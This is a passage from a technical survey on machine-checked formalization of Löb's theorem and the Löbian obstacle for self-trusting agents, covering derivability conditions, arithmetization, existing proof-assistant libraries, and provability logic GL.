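  have l8 : Prov (imp (box s) (box p)) := mp (mp (ax2 _ _ _) l6) (D3 s)
  have l9 : Prov (imp (box s) p) := trans l8 h
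  exact mp l9 (D1 (mp l3 l9))
```

The names l2 to l9 match the lines of the table. The proof imports no library and uses no classical logic, so it should carry over to Rocq and Agda with little change. The object theory needs only modus ponens and two constructively valid axioms about implication.

The theorem covers every agent whose notion of proof meets the hypotheses, whether the agent reasons in PA, ZFC or higher-order logic. But it doesn't show that any particular agent meets them, and they can hold even when □ doesn't mean provability. For example, if □φ is a trivially true sentence for every φ, then D1, D2 and D3 all hold, and φ itself can serve as the diagonal sentence. The theorem is still correct in that case but has nothing to do with trust in proofs.

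### The theorem about PA

In the concrete theorem, T is PA and □ is an arithmetical formula expressing provability in PA. Once D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma are proved for that formula, the theorem follows from the conditional one in one line. Building the formula takes extra work, but the concrete theorem applies to a specific agent, one that searches for proofs in PA, and has no hypotheses about □.

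The object theory could also be higher-order logic (HOL) instead of PA. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues formally defined the inference system of the HOL Light kernel, including its rules for making definitions, and proved it sound. An agent that reasons in HOL could therefore start from an existing, machine-checked definition of "provable in HOL". But a soundness proof doesn't supply D3, which requires a proof inside the object theory about that theory's own proofs and has to hold whether or not the theory is sound.

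It seems best to prove the conditional theorem first and to model the agent using only that theorem's hypotheses. A later proof of D1 to D3 for PA then makes the result concrete without changes to the agent.

### What the model of the agent adds

Neither version of Löb's theorem involves an agent. Formalizing the obstacle itself therefore requires definitions from the 2013 paper that no logic library is likely to contain: a type of actions, a sentence Do(b) for each action b, the goal G, and the condition that T proves the child follows its criterion.

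The quantifier over actions needs the most care. The parent's trust has the form

∀b (□φ(ḃ) → φ(b)).

The dot on ḃ means that we substitute the numeral for b into the formula before coding it. Without the dot, □ would apply to the code of a single formula containing the letter b, and the truth of the resulting statement wouldn't depend on which action b is.

*Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) uses versions of the diagonal lemma and of all three derivability conditions that allow free variables. The obstacle can manage with less. Suppose T also proves

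□(∀x φ(x)) → ∀b □φ(ḃ),

which says that a proof of a general claim yields a proof of each instance. Together with the parent's trust, this gives □(∀x φ(x)) → ∀x φ(x). The ordinary form of Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence ∀x φ(x), then shows that T proves φ(b) for all b at once. If the child has a fixed finite list of actions, even this is unnecessary, because one can apply the ordinary theorem to each action separately.

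So far, Löb's theorem rules out only one way of approving the child. If T includes no information about the child except its criterion, it seems that no argument in T is enough to approve it. The proof below isn't from the 2013 paper, so a formalizer should check it before relying on it.

Let T be PA with three new atomic sentences, A (the parent builds the child), B (the child acts) and G (the goal), and two new axioms:

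- A → B
- B → □(B → G), where □ means provability in T itself.

Suppose T proves A → G. In that proof, replace A and B everywhere by 0 = 0, and G by 0 = 1. Every logical step remains valid, and PA's axioms turn into axioms of PA. The first new axiom becomes trivial. The second becomes □(B → G), since the box contains only a number coding the original sentence, which the replacement doesn't change. The last line becomes 0 = 0 → 0 = 1, so PA refutes □(B → G). But PA proves that if T is inconsistent, T proves everything, including B → G. PA therefore proves that T is consistent. Since T contains PA, PA also proves its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem if PA is consistent.

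This version is closer to what people usually mean by the obstacle. It also shows that avoiding the obstacle would require T to prove more about the child than that it acts on proofs in T. The conditional theorem alone is not enough to formalize the argument. The formalization also needs a concrete definition of derivations, because the replacement works through a proof step by step.

### Agents with a limit on proof length

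A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length k. Let □_k φ mean that T has a proof of φ of length at most k. D1 must then be stated with proof lengths, because a proof of φ of length ℓ gives a proof of □_ℓ φ, and the length of that second proof also matters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for such agents, so a limit on resources doesn't by itself remove the obstacle.

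The original bounded theorem assumed that T can verify a proof of length ℓ with a proof of length proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound, which is weaker but still enough. It then uses the theorem, which also prevents the tiling agent from trusting its child, to show that two copies of a program cooperate. The program, DupocBot(k), cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates. When it plays a copy of itself, let φ be the claim that it cooperates. If φ has a proof of length at most k, the program finds it and cooperates, so □_k φ → φ holds by design. The bounded theorem then gives φ for all large enough k, so both copies cooperate.

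The required size of k is unknown. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ of length k. The bounded version is better left for later because it requires tracking the length of every proof in the derivation, which the unbounded theorem does not require.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

A common objection to the obstacle is that a realistic agent would assign probabilities to claims rather than insist on proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

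Armstrong's argument replaces □φ by □_a φ, which now means that the agent's probability for φ is at least 1 − a. An agent of this kind can know its own probabilities only approximately, up to an error that can be as small as we like but never zero. D3 therefore becomes

□_a φ → □_c □_{a+b} φ, for any b, c > 0.

The small loss b stops the proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose the diagonal sentence is ψ ↔ (□_b ψ → φ). The argument up to line 9 gives □_d ψ → φ only for some d smaller than b. To reach line 10, we would need □_b ψ → φ, which doesn't follow because □_b ψ is a weaker premise than □_d ψ.

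That alone wouldn't rule out another proof, but there is also a counterexample. Let φ be a contradiction. The agent can prove ¬φ, so it can prove that ¬φ has probability at least 0.99. If it knows that the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, it can prove that φ has probability at most 0.01. It can then refute □_{0.1} φ, the claim that φ has probability at least 0.9, so it proves □_{0.1} φ → φ. But it doesn't prove φ, assuming it is consistent.

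The objection therefore succeeds against the theorem, but it doesn't yet give an agent that trusts its successors. The counterexample concerns a φ the agent can already refute, while trust in a successor requires □_a φ → φ, or something like it, for claims the agent hasn't settled. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky says the obstacle isn't resolved until there is a computable version of the probabilistic theory and a worked-out self-modifying agent using it. The existence proof for that theory uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute the probabilities. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong offered no positive results about tiling, and they sketch some for agents that maximize expected utility.

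Another proposed way to avoid the obstacle is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs a logic of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem isn't derivable, for agents who don't always know whether they know something. One way to get such a logic is to drop the modal axiom that corresponds to D3. This is reasonable for human belief, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on proofs in PA, because D3 holds for provability in PA whichever axioms the agent's logic includes.

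*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle disappears, even with no new axioms, if the agent has a suitable mapping between its formal statements and the world. A commenter replied that the 2013 proofs seem to apply unchanged to such an agent. That reply seems right unless the mapping changes the criterion for action, since the obstacle depends only on that criterion and on what T proves.

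Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters in practice, since people predict their own behavior well enough and software tools routinely prove facts about programs. Such tools usually prove one specific property of a program, which Löb's theorem permits. The obstacle arises when the program is itself a prover and the property is that everything it proves is true. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar showed that HOL has a model inside HOL if set theory does. The extra assumption is expected, because without it HOL would prove its own consistency.

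### Machine-checked work on the obstacle

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a formalization of the obstacle itself, with agents, actions and a successor. The closest work is the HOL4 project by Ramana Kumar and others. The reflection principle that Fallenstein and Kumar implemented there needs a large-cardinal axiom, but they didn't prove that an agent without such an axiom must fail.

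Kumar's slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe the aim as a system that always satisfies some safety property but can otherwise improve itself in any way. Too little self-trust prevents even simple self-modifications, and too much makes the reasoning about successors unsound. The slides outline an HOL formalization of Botworld, MIRI's toy environment for self-modifying agents, together with a suggester-verifier design like that of Fallenstein and Soares. The slides' definitions of the environment and the suggester could help someone formalize a detailed agent, but formalizing the obstacle requires only the sentences Do(b), the goal and the criterion.

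## Arithmetization: building the provability predicate

The conditional version of Löb's theorem assumes a provability predicate □, the conditions D1 to D3 and a diagonal sentence. Arithmetization constructs these for an actual theory T such as PA. It has four steps:

1. Code terms, formulas and proofs as numbers or finite sets.
2. Write formulas of T that define substitution and "w codes a proof of x".
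3. Prove the diagonal lemma.
4. Prove D1, D2 and D3.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes a Lean 4 library called Foundation that contains all four steps and Löb's theorem, so nobody has to repeat this work for PA in Lean. Someone who uses another proof assistant or object theory may still have to repeat part of the work, and most of that work goes into D3.

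### Coding a small formula

T can talk only about numbers, so a formula has to become a number before T can say anything about it. A pairing function turns two numbers into one without losing information. A standard choice is

⟨a, b⟩ = (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b.

Here is a toy coding that labels constants with 0, equations with 1 and implications with 2:

- The constant 0 gets the code ⟨0, 0⟩ = 0, and the constant 1 gets ⟨0, 1⟩ = 2.
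- An equation gets ⟨1, ⟨left side, right side⟩⟩. So 0 = 0 has the code ⟨1, 0⟩ = 1, and 0 = 1 has the code ⟨1, ⟨0, 2⟩⟩ = ⟨1, 5⟩ = 26.
- An implication gets ⟨2, ⟨premise, conclusion⟩⟩. So 0 = 1 → 0 = 0 has the code ⟨2, ⟨26, 1⟩⟩ = ⟨2, 379⟩ = 73150.

This coding turns rules of logic into equations between numbers. Modus ponens derives the formula with code c from the formulas with codes a and b exactly when b = ⟨2, ⟨a, c⟩⟩, and T can express this equation with addition and multiplication. The consistency of T becomes the claim that no number codes a proof of the formula with code 26.

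A full coding also covers variables and quantifiers, which formalizers have handled in different ways. Russell O'Connor, who proved the first incompleteness theorem in Coq, gave every variable a name, as textbooks do, and later thought this may have been a mistake. The usual alternative is de Bruijn indices, which replace each bound variable with a number that points to its quantifier. Then ∀x (x = x) and ∀y (y = y) are the same formula, so nobody has to prove that renaming a bound variable is harmless. Foundation uses indices only for bound variables and keeps free variables separate.

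### Coding lists and proofs

A proof is a list of formulas in which each entry is an axiom or follows from earlier entries. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, writes this definition almost directly as a formula. Let |w| be the length of the list w and wᵢ its entry at position i, counting from 0. Then Prf(w, x) holds if:

- w is not empty and its last entry is x;
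- for every i < |w|, either wᵢ is an axiom or there are j, k < i such that w_j is the implication from w_k to wᵢ.

The provability predicate Prov(x) is ∃w Prf(w, x), and □φ is Prov applied to the code of φ.

The notation wᵢ is hard to express in T, because w has to be a single number and T has no operation that extracts the entries of a list. Gödel solved this with remainders. For example, the pair of numbers (8, 2) codes the list 2, 3, since dividing 8 by 1 + 2 = 3 leaves 2 and dividing it by 1 + 2 · 2 = 5 leaves 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every finite list has such a pair. O'Connor used this method and therefore had to prove the Chinese remainder theorem first.

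Another method treats each number as a finite set whose elements are the positions of the 1s in the number's binary expansion. The number 11 is 1011 in binary, with 1s at positions 0, 1 and 3 from the right, so it codes the set {0, 1, 3}. A list is then a set of (position, entry) pairs. Foundation uses this coding, which gives T a small set theory with unions, products and functions, but the formalizer first has to define powers of 2 from addition and multiplication. Saitou and Noguchi do this following a result by Haim Gaifman and Costas Dimitracopoulos.

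A formalizer can avoid both methods by choosing an object theory whose basic objects are finite sets. Lawrence Paulson did this in Isabelle with HF, the theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose elements are also hereditarily finite. HF is as strong as PA, and pairs and lists are easy to define in it. But the resulting theorems are about HF, so applying them to an agent that reasons in PA requires a translation between the theories.

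Bailitis instead adds list operations to the language of PA, along with axioms about them. This shortens the definitions, but the extended theory is no longer PA, so proving the result for PA itself would still require defining the list operations in arithmetic.

### Constructing the diagonal sentence

For a formula θ(x), the diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ θ(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code of ψ. Foundation follows the standard construction:

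1. Let sub(x) be the code of the sentence that results from taking the formula with code x and putting the number x itself in place of its free variable.
2. Let δ(x) be the formula "for every y, if y = sub(x), then θ(y)".
3. Let d be the code of δ, and let ψ be δ(d).

By definition, ψ means that θ holds for sub(d). Substituting d for the variable in δ gives ψ, so sub(d) is the code of ψ. T therefore proves the equivalence if it can prove that sub(d) has this value, which takes one specific computation, and that it has no other value. For Löb's theorem, θ(x) is Prov(x) → φ.

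Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, make this requirement an explicit assumption in Isabelle. Their only assumption about substitution is a formula S(x, y) for which T proves the correct value and its uniqueness. They also offer a variant, which they call soft substitution, that forms the sentence ∃x (x = n ∧ φ(x)) instead of the equivalent φ(n). This only adds symbols around φ, so the coded operation doesn't have to analyze the structure of φ. This simplification helps only with the diagonal lemma, because the usual definition of a proof includes the rule that ∀x φ(x) implies φ(t), which needs ordinary substitution.

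### Proving D1 and D2

For D2, let w be a proof of φ → ψ and w′ a proof of φ. T has to prove that w, followed by w′ and then ψ, is a proof, by checking the positions in w, the positions in w′ and the last position.

Each case takes a line on paper, but to derive them inside the formal calculus, Bailitis needed more than twenty lemmas, such as "x < y or y < x or x = y" and "if x < y and y < z, then x < z". Bailitis used a tool by Mark Koch for building proofs in first-order logic interactively, and thinks that D2 would most likely have been impossible without it.

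D1 then follows by induction on the actual proof of φ. If φ is an axiom, T proves that the list containing only φ is a proof. If φ comes from earlier formulas by modus ponens, D2 combines their proofs.

In Coq one can assume a form of Church's thesis, that arithmetic can represent every function Coq can define. This immediately gives a formula that is provable for exactly the theorems of T, and Bailitis uses it for short proofs of the diagonal lemma and the first incompleteness theorem. Bailitis also shows, with a trick by Andrzej Mostowski, that this approach doesn't extend to Löb's theorem.

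For example, let Prov′(x) be "Prov(x) and x ≠ 26", where 26 is the code of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, Prov′ is true of exactly the same numbers as Prov, and it satisfies D1. But T proves ¬Prov′(26) by pure logic, so T proves its own consistency when consistency is expressed using Prov′. D2 fails for Prov′. A formalizer who checks only that the predicate is true of the right numbers would not notice the difference.

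### Why D3 takes the most work

D3 is the condition that T proves □φ → □□φ. The usual proof uses a more general fact about Σ1 sentences. A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has property P", where a finite computation can check whether a given number has P. □φ is an example, because it means that some number codes a proof of φ.

Every true Σ1 sentence is provable in T, since T can carry out the computation that checks the number. This is a fact about T that we prove from outside, and it is closely related to D1. For D3, T itself has to prove the corresponding implication:

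σ → □σ, for every Σ1 sentence σ.

Setting σ to □φ gives D3.

The implication can fail for formulas with free variables. This complicates the natural proof, by induction on how σ is built, because the parts of a sentence may have free variables. For example, if □ applies to the code of the formula x = 0, with the variable x left in it, then □(x = 0) means that T proves ∀x (x = 0). When x is 0, the implication x = 0 → □(x = 0) then has a true premise and, if T is consistent, a false conclusion.

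The dot notation introduced for the tiling agent solves this problem, because □(ẋ = 0) is true when x is 0. To define the dot inside T, the formalizer needs a function that maps each number n to the code of its numeral, and must prove how this function interacts with substitution.

T then proves φ(x) → □φ(ẋ) for basic formulas and extends it to all others. For addition, the claim is

x + y = z → □(ẋ + ẏ = ż),

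and T proves it by induction on y. If y = 0, the sentence in the box follows from an axiom. If T has a proof for y, one more axiom about addition turns it into a proof for y + 1. Multiplication is similar. "And" and "or" take a few steps each. For ∃x φ(x), a proof of φ for one number gives a proof of the existential sentence. For "φ(x) holds for all x < y", T combines the proofs for all smaller numbers into one, again by induction on y.

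Each induction takes place inside T and is about coded proofs, so a formalizer has to handle three levels at once: the proof assistant, T, and the coded proofs.

The restriction to Σ1 sentences is necessary. Suppose that T proved σ → □σ for every sentence σ. Take σ to be Gödel's sentence, so that T proves σ ↔ ¬□σ. Then T would prove that σ implies both □σ and ¬□σ, so it would prove ¬σ and hence □σ. By D1, T would also prove □¬σ. By D2, it would then prove □(0 = 1), and so its own inconsistency.

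Coding lists is easier with finite sets than with numbers, but the dot notation is harder. A number has one standard numeral, whereas a set with elements a and b can be built by adding either element first, so it has no single obvious term. Bailitis reports that Paulson found this part extremely tedious and the literature unreliable. Paulson called a crucial passage in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic "quite wrong", and the treatment by Stanisław Świerczkowski, which he followed, "at best ambiguous".

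### Formalizations before Foundation

Natarajan Shankar published the first machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, using the Boyer-Moore prover and a theory of finite sets. Proving the theorem requires a formula that correctly represents proofs, but T doesn't have to prove general facts about provability. Later projects could therefore prove the theorem without D2 or D3.

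O'Connor's object theory, NN, resembles Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic laws of addition and multiplication but no induction. He proved that NN can represent every primitive recursive function, meaning every function that a program with bounded loops can compute. Proof checking is primitive recursive, so he obtained a provability predicate from an ordinary definition of a proof checker. According to Saitou and Noguchi, his development takes several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem as axioms.

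John Harrison's proof in HOL Light avoids even more reasoning inside the theory. He constructed an arithmetical formula that is true of exactly the codes of provable sentences. He also formalized Alfred Tarski's theorem that no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the codes of true sentences. The provable sentences are therefore not the same as the true ones, so a theory that proves only truths leaves some truth unproved. For the second incompleteness theorem, Harrison assumes D1 to D3.

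Paulson's 2015 development was the first to prove D1 to D3 for an actual theory, and it contains both incompleteness theorems for HF. He uses named variables for formulas and de Bruijn indices for their codes. He did not prove Löb's theorem, but Bailitis added it in just over 100 lines of Isabelle, which shows how little work remains once D3 is available.

By comparison, Bailitis's Coq development has about 2,450 lines, in addition to existing libraries for first-order logic and computability. It proves D1 and D2 for the extended arithmetic, but not D3. One file takes more than half an hour to compile. Saitou and Noguchi cite Bailitis's thesis for a formalization of Löb's theorem in Rocq, Coq's current name, but that theorem is conditional on D1 to D3, and the thesis provides no predicate in Coq that satisfies all three.

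Popescu and Traytel leave the logic unspecified. They assume a type of formulas, some coding of them, and two notions of provability, one for T and one for a possibly weaker theory that verifies the computations. From these they derive abstract versions of both incompleteness theorems and of Löb's theorem. They show, for example, that codes for whole proofs are needed only for the harder half of the first theorem and for J. Barkley Rosser's stronger version, while the second theorem uses only the provability predicate.

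They also found an assumption that textbooks leave out, which they call clean representability. If a number doesn't code any proof, T must be able to refute the claim that it is a proof of φ. They tested the abstract theorems by applying them twice, in the Archive of Formal Proofs entries Goedel_HFSet_Semantic and Goedel_HFSet_Semanticless. Judging by the names, both use hereditarily finite sets, and only one relies on a notion of truth for those sets.

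In 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein (who also co-wrote the reflective-oracle paper) took a different approach in Agda. Their object theory is a dependent type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so "φ is provable" means that some program has type φ. They represent programs as syntax trees, so they don't need to encode them as numbers.

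They prove Löb's theorem assuming a quine, a program that outputs its own source code, which serves as the diagonal sentence. They also derive it for any sufficiently strong formalization of type theory that has, among other things, a function for quoting its own terms. This could be a good basis for an agent that reasons in type theory, but it doesn't directly apply to an agent that reasons in PA.

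### How Foundation proves D1 to D3

Saitou and Noguchi knew of no earlier proof of both incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic. Their base theory, IΣ1, has the basic laws of arithmetic and allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. PA allows induction for every formula, so it contains IΣ1.

Foundation avoids writing derivations inside IΣ1 by working with models. A model of IΣ1 is any structure in which the axioms of IΣ1 are true. By the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which Foundation also contains, IΣ1 proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model. The library therefore fixes an arbitrary model V and proves facts about V by ordinary Lean reasoning.

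The project's online guide, by Formalized Formal Logic, illustrates this with exponentiation. One defines the relation "y is 2 to the power x" in V, writes a formula that defines it, and proves in Lean that every x in V has such a y. The completeness theorem then shows that IΣ1 proves the corresponding sentence, without anyone having to construct the derivation.

V can contain infinitely large numbers as well as ordinary ones, so Lean's induction on natural numbers doesn't apply to it. The formalizer can use only the induction that IΣ1 allows, and each time has to show that a simple enough formula defines the property in question. Saitou and Noguchi use Aesop, an automatic search procedure for Lean, for most of these checks.

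They define terms, formulas and proofs by one general construction. Consider terms built from variables, constants and function symbols. Given a set C of codes, let Φ(C) contain:

- the codes of all variables and constants;
- the codes of all terms formed by applying a function symbol to terms in C.

The set of term codes is a fixed point of Φ, meaning a set C with Φ(C) = C. Foundation proves that such fixed points exist in V if adding elements to C never removes any from Φ(C), if membership in Φ(C) depends on only finitely many elements of C, and if a simple formula defines Φ. A term's code is larger than the codes of its parts, so whether a code x is in Φ(C) depends only on elements of C smaller than x. With this extra property, the fixed point also has a simple definition, and T can prove facts about all terms by induction on their structure. The same theorem also gives the sets of codes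 for formulas and proofs.

The models also show why D3 is harder than D1. The central lemma in Foundation is that if a Σ1 sentence σ is true in V, then V contains a code for a proof of σ. When V is the ordinary natural numbers, the code belongs to an actual proof, as in D1. In another model, the number that makes σ true may be infinitely large, and so may the "proof". For example, PA has a model in which some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, although no actual proof exists. The lemma must hold in such models too, so its proof can't rely on an actual computation. The lemma and the completeness theorem together imply that IΣ1 proves σ → □σ.

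Foundation keeps the abstract argument separate from this construction, much as Popescu and Traytel do. It defines in Lean the conditions D1, D2 and D3 on a predicate and the condition that a theory has diagonal sentences. It derives the second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem from these conditions, then shows that the concrete predicate meets them. A formalizer of the Löbian obstacle can state the agent's theorem under the abstract conditions and apply it to PA at the end.

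### What Foundation offers for the obstacle

The concrete version of Löb's theorem applies to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains IΣ1 and whose set of axioms can be defined by a simple formula. Foundation proves that PA meets these conditions and is consistent. It follows as a short corollary that PA fails to prove □σ → σ for some σ, which is the core of the obstacle for PA.

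Foundation also contains a proof that IΣ1 proves □(□σ → σ) → □σ, the arithmetical form of the main axiom of GL. It has a version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with free variables, which is a starting point for an agent whose criterion quantifies over actions. The formalizer may still have to derive the rule □(∀x φ(x)) → ∀b □φ(ḃ) from the library's definition of a proof.

The results don't yet cover agents that reason in set theory. Foundation defines theories such as ZFC, but incompleteness for arithmetic doesn't automatically carry over to a theory in another language. The missing tool is interpretability, a translation of arithmetic into set theory that preserves theorems. Saitou and Noguchi list it as future work and know of no formalization in any proof assistant.

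The formalization also cannot yet cover agents with a limit on proof length, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem needs bounds on the length of derivations. A proof by models shows that a derivation exists but gives no such bound. Saitou and Noguchi agree that constructing actual derivations would be worthwhile, because that method would work in much weaker theories.

Foundation has one result about long proofs. For a suitable function f and a number e, it constructs a sentence meaning "no proof of this sentence has a code below f(e)". The sentence is true and T proves it, but every T-proof of it has a code of at least f(e). A proof with n characters has a code of roughly 2ⁿ in this library, so with a fast-growing f even the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

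Saitou and Noguchi did the main work between 2023 and 2025, including a later theorem about GL, and used no AI-generated code in it. On September 4, 2024, the proofs of both incompleteness theorems had no unproved steps. Reservoir's *Foundation* page lists Löb's theorem among the results, and the package depends on Mathlib and a fixed version of Lean. The online guide describes older code with different theorem names, so the version tagged v1, which the paper describes, is safer to use.

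### How weak the theory can be

The first incompleteness theorem in Foundation holds for extensions of R₀, a theory far weaker than PA. The axioms of R₀ are the rules for equality, the correct values of n + m and n · m for all particular numbers n and m, the inequality n ≠ m for each pair of different numbers, and, for each n, the list of numbers below n. R₀ proves 2 + 3 = 5 but not that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Its axioms are enough to verify any particular computation, so R₀ proves every true Σ1 sentence.

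D2 and D3 are statements about all proofs, so checking particular cases isn't enough. Some of Bailitis's lemmas for D2 need induction, which neither R₀ nor Robinson arithmetic has. IΣ1 has enough induction for all three conditions. Below IΣ1 the standard argument may fail. It is an open problem whether Samuel Buss's S¹₂, a much-studied weak theory, proves σ → □σ for all Σ1 sentences, and one has to prove a sharper statement about a smaller class of sentences instead.

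A new development that only needs PA would be simpler if it assumed full induction. One would still have to show that each property is definable by a formula, but would not have to bound the formula's complexity. In Lean this choice no longer matters, because Foundation already contains the development for IΣ1 and its theorems apply to PA.

In the table, "conditional" means that the theorem assumes the derivability conditions. A dash means that neither Bailitis nor Saitou and Noguchi report such a proof.

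| Work | System and object theory | D1 | D2 | D3 | Second incompleteness | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | Coq, NN | Follows from representability | – | – | With extra axioms | – |
| Harrison | HOL Light, arithmetic | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Conditional | Only for 0 = 1, conditional |
| Paulson, with Löb's theorem by Bailitis | Isabelle, HF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
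| Popescu and Traytel | Isabelle, abstract | From representability | Assumed | Assumed | Conditional | Conditional |
| Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein | Agda, type theory | – | – | – | – | From a quine or a quotation function |
| Bailitis | Coq, PA with lists | Yes | Yes | Open | Conditional | Conditional |
| Saitou and Noguchi | Lean 4, IΣ1 and extensions such as PA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

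## Provability logic GL: when it can replace arithmetic, and where it exists

Every theorem of GL holds when □ is read as provability in PA, and a program can decide whether GL proves a given formula. Someone formalizing a Löbian argument can therefore prove part of it in GL and bring in arithmetic only at the end. GL can't express a whole tiling argument, because it has no quantifiers and only one box, while these arguments quantify over actions and often involve several theories.

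### Axioms and rules

A formula of GL consists of letters such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. The formula ◇A is short for ¬□¬A, which means that T doesn't refute A. GL has these axioms and rules:

- every propositional tautology;
- distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- Löb's axiom: □(□A → A) → □A;
- modus ponens;
- necessitation: if GL proves A, then GL proves □A.

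Necessitation corresponds to D1 and distribution to D2. GL needs no axiom for D3, because □A → □□A follows from its other axioms and rules. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since □B implies □A, A implies □B → B. By necessitation and distribution, □A then implies □(□B → B). Löb's axiom gives □B, which implies □□A. Saitou and Noguchi still include □A → □□A as an axiom in Lean to avoid this derivation.

A realization f translates formulas of GL into sentences of T. It assigns a sentence to each propositional letter, keeps the connectives, and replaces □ with the provability predicate of T. GL is arithmetically sound, which means that if GL proves A, then T proves f(A) for every realization f. The proof is by induction on the derivation in GL and uses D1, D2 and the version of Löb's theorem that T itself proves. A formalizer has to prove soundness only once. After that, each derivation in GL gives a theorem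 of T for every choice of sentences.

### Models and the decision procedure

A finite model of GL has finitely many worlds and a transitive accessibility relation in which no world is accessible from itself. Each propositional letter is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. If no world is accessible from w, then every formula □A is true at w, including □⊥.

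The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain of accessible worlds that starts from it. A world of rank 0 has no accessible worlds. Ranks give a quick proof that Löb's axiom is true everywhere. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at w but □A is false there. Among the worlds accessible from w where A is false, pick one with the lowest rank and call it v. Every world accessible from v has lower rank and is also accessible from w, so A is true there. Therefore □A is true at v. Since □A → A is also true at v, A is true at v, which contradicts the choice of v. The trust formula □p → p, however, is false at any world of rank 0 where p is false.

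Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete for these models: if A is true at every world of every finite model, GL proves A. The usual method for modal logics uses infinite sets of formulas as worlds, but this fails for GL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), …

Any finite number of these formulas can be true together, but making all of them true would require an infinite chain of accessible worlds. Completeness proofs for GL therefore build worlds only from the subformulas of A and their negations.

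Completeness lets a formalizer replace a derivation in GL with a check of finite models. A program can do the checking, since it only has to search trees of bounded depth. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the formula, though it may take a long time. Suppose, for example, that a child has two possible actions, and let p and q say that each action is good enough. The obstacle for this child is

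□((□p → p) ∧ (□q → q)) → □(p ∧ q).

If T proves that both claims are true if T proves them, then T proves both claims. A decision procedure can establish this formula without a handwritten derivation.

### The fixed-point theorem and the example ¬□p

The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, shows that many of the self-referential sentences from the diagonal lemma have equivalents without self-reference. If every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a box, then there is a formula D, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). GL also proves that any two such formulas are equivalent.

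Gödel's sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. We can solve this equation on a linear frame, which has one world of each rank and where each world can access every world of lower rank.

| Rank | Accessible ranks | □p | p, which equals ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | True | False | False |
| 1 | 0 | False | True | True |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | False | True | True |

At rank 0, □p is true because no worlds are accessible, so p is false. At rank 1, p is false at the one accessible world, so □p is false and p is true. The same holds at all higher ranks. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same values, so the solution is D = ¬□⊥. In arithmetic, this means Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that T is consistent.

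We can fill in the table from the top because p occurs only inside a box, so p's value at each rank depends only on values at lower ranks. When p occurs outside a box, an equation may have no solution or more than one. For example, p ↔ ¬p has no solution even at rank 0, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

The calculation can stop at rank k, where k is the number of different boxed subformulas of A(p), because the values are constant from that rank on. A formula □B that is false at one rank of the linear frame is false at all higher ranks, so it changes value at most once. If no boxed subformula changes value between two neighboring ranks, none changes later. In the example k = 1, so ranks 0 and 1 are enough.

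We can turn a table into a formula using □ⁿ⊥, which stands for ⊥ with n boxes in front. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at rank n, so combinations of such formulas can describe any table that becomes constant. Linear frames are enough for formulas without letters, because GL proves every such formula that is true on all linear frames. Saitou and Noguchi have a Lean proof of this.

This table method doesn't work for equations with other letters, but there is a simple rule for equations that begin with a box or a diamond. Gignoux (2026), in *Proofs as Coalgebras*, uses these solutions, which come from a construction by Lisa Reidhaar-Olson:

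- p ↔ □B(p) has the solution □B(⊤);
- p ↔ ◇B(p) has the solution ◇B(⊥).

Here ⊤ is a trivially true formula. Since ¬□p is the same as ◇¬p, the rule for diamonds gives ◇¬⊥, which is again ¬□⊥. For Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, the rule for boxes gives □⊤. GL proves □⊤, which answers Henkin's question in one step.

The self-referential sentence p in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies p ↔ (□p → q). If we write r for □p, then r ↔ □(r → q), which has the solution □(⊤ → q), or simply □q. So p is equivalent to □q → q, which is the trust statement □φ → φ with q for φ.

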